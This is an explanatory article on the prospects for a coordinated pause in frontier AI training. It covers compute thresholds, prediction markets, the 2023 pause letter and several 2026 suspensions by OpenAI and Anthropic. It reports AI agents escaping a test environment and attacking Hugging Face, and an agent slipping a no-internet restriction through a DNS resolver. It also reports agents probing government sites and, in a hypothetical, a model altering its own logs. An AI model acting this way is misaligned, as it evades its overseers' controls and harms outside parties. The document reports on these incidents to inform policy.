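# Likelihood and duration of a coordinated pause on frontier AI training

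## What would count as a coordinated pause on frontier AI training?

A coordinated pause on frontier AI training happens when two or more rival developers or states stop that training together, or when a government imposes a stop on all developers under its law. Frontier training means training a model meant to match or exceed the most capable models in existence. The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* recounts that the letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The idea came back in 2026, when leading developers put off or suspended some of their own training, but no coordinated pause had taken place by early December of that year. How likely one is depends partly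 on which events count, and that is hard to decide without knowing how companies make these models.

### How developers build a frontier model

The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. A developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model has learned the patterns in the examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

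In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on narrower material or uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as filters and web access tools, and the developer decides who may use it. The developer can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or publish the weights. Anyone can download and run a model with published weights, called an "open-weight" model, and nobody can recall it.

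A pause could apply to any of these stages. A few years ago, pausing pretraining would have stopped most progress, because most gains came from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting finished models use more computing power on each question. A company could therefore stop pretraining for a year and still end up with noticeably better models.

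### Why limits usually attach to training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year, even running constantly at full speed.

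Their case for regulating by training compute is mostly practical. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. A developer can estimate the amount before a run begins, and an outsider, such as the cloud company that owns the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high limit doesn't affect small firms. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger, but a pause can't rely on them because it aims to prevent training, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

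A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule forbids or regulates a training run. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that models above it pose a "systemic risk", and their developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the European threshold as in force and the American one as revoked. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, added a cost threshold. The bill would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and also cost more than $100 million. The European and American thresholds triggered duties to report and test, whereas a pause would forbid training runs above a threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend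 a more limited use of compute, as a first filter, with closer tests determining what a developer must do.

Training compute has known weaknesses as a measure. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed ceiling becomes looser each year. People also disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, while the AI Act's recitals include post-training and the generation of synthetic data. The 1% figure dates from 2024, before developers relied so heavily on post-training, so it is a weak basis for a rule today. Compute used to run a model after training isn't counted. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. These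 figures are illustrative, not measured, but such a model would fall below both the European and the former American threshold.

### Why a few companies and two countries matter most

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each can do only one or two a year. A short pause that fell between two runs would therefore have little effect on a developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, all with wide margins of error. These totals include the chips that serve customers, which made up roughly half of OpenAI's.

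OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a government that wanted to stop training could target the companies that own the hardware as well as those that rent it. The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

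The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated frontier training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, as Poleg charts it. China has far less hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main hope for a domestic supply, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The two countries are much closer in results. In an essay excerpted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The US government could stop most of the world's frontier training by itself, but doing so would put that lead at risk.

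### Five events that go by the name of a pause

News reports use "pause" loosely. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the same action by OpenAI as both a slowdown and a pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, used "pausing" for a halt to reinforcement learning. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining" of its next model. Lotz (2026) also used "delays" in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, but StanislavKrym called it a pause in a headline.

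At least five different events hide behind the word. The cases below are invented, as is the developer Halden.

| Invented case | What it is | Does frontier training stop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halden finishes a model in May, finds that it can break into power-grid software, and keeps it off the market until September. Its next model trains on schedule. | Postponed release | No |
| Halden puts off pretraining its next model for two months to improve security. Its rivals carry on. | Unilateral delay | At one company |
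| Halden and three rivals each promise to increase the compute of their largest run by no more than half in a year. | Slowdown | No |
| Halden and three rivals agree to start no run above 10²⁷ FLOP for six months, and a shared auditor checks. | Industry-wide halt | At the companies that signed |
| The United States and China sign a treaty that bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and sends inspectors into data centers. | Halt by government order or treaty | In both countries |

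A postponed release is the weakest of these, because the model already exists and the company's researchers may be using it to build the next one. If AI systems do a growing share of that work, a process known as recursive self-improvement, holding a model back from customers may hardly slow frontier development.

A slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately slowing progress while training continues. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed this in September 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of frontier companies, has a similar aim. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to stop.

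Only an industry-wide halt and a halt by government order or treaty are coordinated pauses. In an industry-wide halt, each company's restraint depends on the others'. Two unilateral delays that happen to overlap do not qualify, because either company can resume without breaking a commitment to the other. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), describe a scheme in which, if one model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, every developer stops work on similar models. They sketch four versions. In the loosest, only public pressure holds the companies to the scheme, and the pause would be hard to distinguish from a series of unilateral delays. In the others, the developers agree among themselves, share an auditor, or are bound by law.

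An agreement between companies also carries a legal risk that a government order avoids. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might bar an agreement to pause.

### Participants, prohibitions, length and leakage

Halts of the same type can still differ widely, mostly along four dimensions. The first is who takes part. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has said it would favour a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. An agreement among American companies alone would not meet that requirement.

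Pauses could also differ in what they forbid. A rule could cover only pretraining runs above a threshold. Alaga and Schuett's scheme is much broader. Developers would stop training and fine-tuning the model that failed and similar models, hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and publish no related research.

A pause can last for a set time or until a condition is met. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds, which could take weeks or might never happen.

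The last dimension is leakage, the capability progress that continues during a halt, whether in secret, in states that have not joined, or within the rules. Verification, the measures parties use to check on each other, addresses secret progress. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into three tasks: keeping monitored data centers within the rules, preventing the diversion of newly made chips, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. Verification does not address progress that the rules allow, such as better algorithms.

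If a halt lasts *T* months and leakage lets capability keep improving at a fraction *p* of its usual pace, the halt delays the frontier by *T* × (1 − *p*) months. A year-long halt with progress at 40% of the usual pace would delay it by about seven months, or less if developers stockpile chips and catch up afterwards.

### How a price or a forecast becomes a probability

Much of the evidence on how likely a pause is consists of percentages from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On a market such as Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 10 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 25% chance will buy it because the expected payout is 25 cents, which pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks the chance is 4% will bet against the event, which pushes the price down. The price settles where the two sides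 balance, and observers read a price of 10 cents as a 10% chance.

That reading is only approximate when the price is low. The contract in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* moves in steps of one cent, so its price can't show whether the chance is 0.2% or 0.8%. Betting against an unlikely event also ties up a lot of money for a small gain. Someone who pays 97 cents for "no" earns at most three cents, perhaps a year later. Unless the exchange pays interest, that may not be worth the trouble even when 3% is plainly too high.

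Metaculus is a forecasting platform without trading. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability, and Metaculus publishes the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Forecasters earn scores instead of profit, and some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive rule under which the score equals the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. If a forecaster believes 80% and reports *q*, the expected score is 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), or 0.2 + 0.6*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. Under a "proper" rule, forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe. With a logarithmic score, for example, the expected score is 0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which peaks at exactly 80%.

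AI systems are now a third source of forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Alexander also complains that resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as yes or no, keep misleading readers of markets and Metaculus. Skill at forecasting does not solve this problem. After American special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas, the prediction market Polymarket ruled that no invasion had taken place, Quartz reported. Its contract required an offensive intended to establish control over territory.

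Questions about an AI pause have the same problem. Kalshi's contract pays if any of four named companies has paused development or training "on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. A Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, required one of the three companies to announce a pause of any length on "all training runs above a certain size", citing safety.

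Suppose both lists include Halden, which has two very large training runs under way. Testers discover that one of the models has been altering its own logs, so Halden announces that it is stopping that run for three weeks on safety grounds, while the other continues. Kalshi's question would resolve yes because Halden has paused training on a model, but the Metaculus question would resolve no because a run of the same size is still going. A forecaster who foresaw this exactly should therefore have entered nearly 100% on Kalshi's question and nearly 0% on the Metaculus question. If Halden had instead announced that it was stopping both runs for a single afternoon, both questions would have resolved yes, though neither event would be a coordinated pause.

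## Did developers slow down after the March 2023 pause letter?

Developers probably did not slow down after the Future of Life Institute's letter. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no public evidence shows that one postponed a frontier training run because of it. That spring, Google was training a model that probably used more compute than GPT-4. The letter may have influenced governments more, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had already made AI a political subject a few months earlier.

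### What the signatories wanted

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, and newspapers reported it a week later. It called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with "all key actors" included. It said governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

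During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The signatories also asked governments for measures including new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of "highly capable AI systems and large pools of computational capability". They did not ask anyone to withdraw a product or stop AI research in general.

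Nobody outside OpenAI could have known exactly where the letter's limit lay. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested a compute threshold but gave no number, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The research group Epoch AI later estimated it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its notes in *Compute-intensive models* give a 90% range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. In November 2023 a start-up, Inflection AI, announced that it had trained a model with about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about half the central estimate for GPT-4 but above the bottom of the range, so it is still unclear whether the model exceeded the limit.

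### Who signed and who declined

The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The best-known signatories included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. DW also listed Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, and researchers at DeepMind. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before publication and people added others' names without their consent. The institute says it then tightened its checks.

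The chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not sign. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports a podcast interview in which Google's Sundar Pichai explained why. Asked why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments. The institute similarly wrote in its FAQ that it believed the labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue. It hoped that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure, but no company offered to go first.

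Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Other critics were at least as worried about AI as the signatories, but people who wanted AI companies restrained did not agree on a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger of AI, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the harms of language models, and others called the letter sensationalist and said it drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. Some of the researchers whose work the letter cited disowned it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

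### What developers trained

The six-month pause would have run from 22 March to 22 September 2023. The table covers that period and the months just after it, when models trained during it would have appeared. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, and most are estimates.

| Developer | Date | Event | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | Releases GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
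| OpenAI | Mid-2023 | Tests a design for GPT-5 in a training run | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 6 November 2023 | Releases GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |
| Google | 10 May 2023 | Releases PaLM 2 and announces that Gemini is in training | 7.3 × 10²⁴ (PaLM 2) | 0.35 |
| Google | 6 December 2023 | Announces Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | Releases Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.19 |
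| Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | Releases Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 |
| Meta | 18 July 2023 | Releases Llama 2 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 0.04 |
| xAI | 12 July 2023 | Musk announces the company | None | None |
| xAI | 4 November 2023 | Releases Grok-1 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.14 |
| Baidu | 27 June 2023 | Releases ERNIE 3.5 | No estimate | Unknown |
| Baidu | 17 October 2023 | Releases ERNIE 4.0 | No estimate | Unknown |
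| Shanghai AI Lab and SenseTime | 6 July 2023 | Release InternLM | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.05 |
| Alibaba | 30 November 2023 | Releases Qwen-72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.06 |

Every model in the table that was released between the letter and 22 September, and for which Epoch AI has an estimate, used less training compute than GPT-4. This doesn't show that developers complied, because the signatories had not asked anyone to stop training models of that size. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developers with known figures were still catching up with GPT-4 and could do a lot of work without exceeding it. The main evidence of whether the letter slowed developers down is therefore what Google and OpenAI did.

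Google is the clearer case. Seven weeks after the date on the letter, it announced that Gemini was in training. Epoch AI estimates that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, took 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4. Both compute figures are rough, but Google also claimed in its technical report that Ultra had the best results to date on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Google has not published the dates of the Ultra run, so some of it may have come after September. Still, Google probably would not have announced in May that its next flagship was in training if it had been observing the pause.

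Speaking by video at an MIT event on 13 April, Altman said that an early draft of the letter had wrongly described OpenAI as training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'* (2023). In May he told a Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. Taken at face value, OpenAI did roughly what the signatories wanted for about as long as they wanted it. But Altman gave the absence of a run as a reason for calling the letter "sort of silly", not as a concession to it, and he added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues.

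The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had been working on GPT-5 since GPT-4 came out, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. In a longer version of the same account, Fanatical Futurist (2025) describes a mid-2023 training run that also tested a new design. The run went slowly, and the results of the project, called Arrakis, were discouraging. Victor and Holmes instead report in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* that engineers began Arrakis in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and that OpenAI had scrapped the launch by the middle of 2023. The accounts disagree on the project's dates and purpose, but both describe the trouble as technical.

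Altman's testimony can still be true, because testing a design for GPT-5 is not the same as training GPT-5. Whether the test would have broken the pause depends on how much compute it used, which OpenAI has not disclosed. GPT-4 Turbo could also be on either side of the limit, because Epoch AI inferred its compute from benchmark scores, a method it finds is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI developer, xAI, less than four months later. He had registered the company in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter was published. Its first model, Grok-1, was trained with about a seventh of GPT-4's compute, so it did not breach the letter's terms. A halt above GPT-4's level would have suited a newcomer starting far below it, whatever Musk's reasons for signing. By February 2025 xAI had released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 17 times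 GPT-4's compute.

A common objection to the letter was that a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute answered in its FAQ that six months was too short for that. The Chinese developers of InternLM and Qwen-72B each used around a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, which supports the institute's answer, at least for those developers, though Baidu may have been closer.

### Why a gap between releases proves little

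OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-4 almost 34 months later and GPT-5 about 29 months after that. It released other models in between, but six months without a new flagship model is normal on this schedule.

The training run takes up only a small part of the development cycle. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips. At full speed, that cluster could do 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations a week and finish in a little over four weeks. Real runs reach perhaps 30 to 50% of full speed, so training would take 9 to 15 weeks. The rest of the cycle goes to design, small trials, data, post-training and safety tests. By Victor and Holmes's account, OpenAI completed GPT-4 in 2022, and it released the model the following March. A six-month pause could therefore fall entirely between two runs, and a model released in May 2023 may have finished training before the letter was published.

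Chips were also scarce. "We're so short on GPUs, the less people use our products, the better," Altman told senators in May (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). These chips both train models and serve customers, so a popular product can delay the next training run. Developers may also think that other work will improve their models more than making them larger. Meyer (2023) reported in April that Altman thought the era of ever-larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways.

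Training runs can also fail. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* summarises the Wall Street Journal's finding that OpenAI had made at least two large runs for GPT-5, each lasting months, and that both fell short of researchers' hopes. In Epoch AI's data, no model exceeded Gemini Ultra's training compute from December 2023 until Grok 3 in February 2025. This 14-month gap, which nobody had agreed to, was more than twice as long as the pause proposed in the letter.

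The totals show no dip in 2023 either. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 21 models above 10²³ FLOP released in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Most of these were far smaller than GPT-4, so the count reflects the industry more than the frontier. At the frontier, GPT-4 came 11 months after Google's PaLM and used about eight times as much compute, while Gemini Ultra came nearly nine months after GPT-4 and used only 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. From PaLM to Gemini Ultra, compute grew about sixfold a year, faster than the long-run rate of four to five times a year in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, although the smaller increase after GPT-4 could be read as a slowdown.

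Most evidence of a delay would be inside the companies. It might be a schedule from early March 2023 with a large training run planned for the summer, a later schedule with the run postponed, and a message from the time in which someone gives the letter as the reason. A cloud provider's records could show that chips reserved for the run sat idle or were used for other work. An outsider could compare American developers, who faced questions from the press and Congress, with Chinese developers, who had less reason to care what the Future of Life Institute thought. If the letter had an effect, the American developers should have slowed relative to the Chinese ones. But there are so few frontier runs in a year that a delay of a few months at one company would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The company delays of 2026 are easier to interpret because the companies announced them and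 gave their reasons.

### The effect on politics

Governments did not impose the moratorium either. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) noted that on the day the news broke, the British government published a paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". European lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act. Within days, campaigners in the United States and Europe pressed lawmakers to rein in OpenAI, and one group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases.

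At the Senate hearing in May, which focused on licensing, Altman was willing to accept oversight but did not offer to stop. Senator Peter Welch compared building an AI system to building a nuclear reactor, which requires a licence, and Altman called the comparison "a great analogy". He also warned that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

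Two weeks later, on 30 May, hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*) and the leaders of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not commit them to any action, so executives who had refused to pause in March could still sign it. Their agreement about the danger is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a halt.

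By November the British government's position had changed a lot since its March paper. That month it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, had become chair of the British government's AI taskforce that summer. The summit did not produce a pause or any binding limit on training.

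The compute thresholds in the AI Act and the American executive order of October 2023 come closest to meeting one of the signatories' requests, that very capable systems be tracked. It is uncertain how much the letter contributed to them, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and ChatGPT had passed 100 million users before the letter appeared. The American threshold was also almost five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so developers could go well past the level at which the signatories had wanted them to stop before they had to report anything.

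### How the organisers and Amodei judge it now

A year after the letter, the institute acknowledged that instead of pausing, companies were putting vast sums into infrastructure for still larger models. Its later campaigns dropped the six-month term. A 2025 statement with 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. The proposed ban has no end date and covers a type of system that did not yet exist, whereas the pause requested in 2023 would have stopped training runs that companies were planning or had already begun.

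Anthropic's chief executive thinks the 2023 pause proposal came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. To him, slowing down to study their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, felt like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

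Amodei has an interest in the question because he ran one of the companies that the letter addressed, and his argument covers only the research. The organisers also hoped to use the time for shared rules and new regulators, neither of which requires a model that can deceive. But the institute conceded in its FAQ that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Whether Amodei or the institute is right, a six-month stop in 2023 would have ended with most of the work undone.

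Amodei's change of mind removes one of the objections that kept company leaders from supporting a slowdown in 2023, though he now proposes slower progress rather than a halt. Pichai's objection that one company achieves little by stopping while the others continue still applies. Amodei's plan relies on agreement among the companies to address it, and he expects some of that coordination to need government support.

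## How close did AI companies come to a coordinated pause in 2026?

AI companies did not come close to a coordinated pause in 2026, but two of them stopped some of their training for safety reasons. OpenAI suspended part of its frontier training twice, in late July and in September. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. On 12 September, between these delays, the leaders of four major developers publicly agreed that progress should slow down. None of them promised to stop if the others did, and each company that suspended work decided for itself when to resume.

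The table lists the main steps and classifies each one.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Type | What stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | 1,386 employees ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing | Request | Nothing |
| Late July to 28 August | OpenAI suspends some reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest run for longer | Unilateral delay | Part of frontier training |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the release of its next model, Astra | Postponed release | The release |
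| 12 September | Amodei proposes pacing, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree | Proposed slowdown | Nothing |
| September to 1 October | OpenAI suspends reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Unilateral delay | Part of frontier training and research |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed its next pretraining run | Unilateral delay | The first stage of one model |
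| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in capability research | Slowdown at one company | One use of each new model, for 14 days |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence | Proposed slowdown that could become a halt | Nothing |

### What the employees asked for in July

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees said they expected AI progress to accelerate once AI systems could do AI research. They thought competition was the main obstacle to slowing it, because every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They also thought that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole frontier at once, so they asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools were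 meant to give society the option of buying time, though the employees did not say when anyone should use it.

The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Such senior support across rival companies is notable, but a request for tools requires nothing of their employers, and the signatories differed somewhat in the personal comments published with the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only internationally and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

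The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic once pledged to pause alone in similar circumstances, but withdrew the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead. Pichai said something similar in 2023.

### OpenAI's first suspension, from late July

News reports describe two OpenAI suspensions with different causes, one in August and one in September. Heath reported the first on 18 August. Lotz describes the second as a delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

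The first began in late July, after OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

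Much of OpenAI's research continued, including smaller training runs and evaluations. The company moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. Its posts of 18 August and 1 September describe stops to reinforcement learning but none to pretraining. The suspension still affected an important part of frontier development, since improvements increasingly come from post-training, but it was much narrower than the halt the 2023 letter called for.

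OpenAI announced the two-week stop after it had ended, when only some of the work was still suspended, including the largest planned reinforcement learning run. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, called this suspension an indefinite halt and quoted Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August, eight days after that article appeared, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The largest run was therefore delayed by about a month.

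The new safeguards also slow work slightly after training resumes, possibly for years. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computing power for the activity.

On 7 August OpenAI separately said it was slowing the release of Astra because the model might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that the launch was delayed by some weeks, partly because of the suspension and partly because OpenAI took extra time over safety.

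OpenAI's leaders described its pause as a first step towards coordination with others. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Before the announcement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was time to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries".

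Anthropic did not take up the idea at once. It responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nolan later reported that Anthropic had followed OpenAI in halting some reinforcement learning, which was another unilateral delay.

### The second suspension, in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was taking a test of its ability to search for information. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it could still use a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and found a way to send questions through it to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The harm was slight, but OpenAI had announced stronger security only a month earlier.

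This time the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped," wrote Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Inference means running a model to get answers or actions from it. If researchers rely on their strongest models to write code and run experiments, stopping internal inference also slows work on later models, which stopping one training run might not do.

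OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, with internet access barred during frontier training, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI has not said exactly when the suspension began. It lasted at least six days, since OpenAI disclosed it on 25 September, and at most 11 if the 20 September incident caused it.

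Reuters dates the incident to 2 September, which would allow a suspension of up to four weeks. The later date, 20 September, is more likely to be right. Kahn takes it from OpenAI's technical report and, writing on Saturday 26 September, places the incident on the previous weekend, which fits the 20th, a Sunday, but not the 2nd, a Wednesday.

Three weeks after training resumed, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems appear. OpenAI suspended training twice in 2026 to make repairs. Each suspension lasted about as long as engineers needed to secure the research systems, and OpenAI had no reason to extend it while a rival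 caught up on safety.

### What four company leaders agreed to on 12 September

Eight days before the second incident, Amodei had argued that every frontier developer should behave as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

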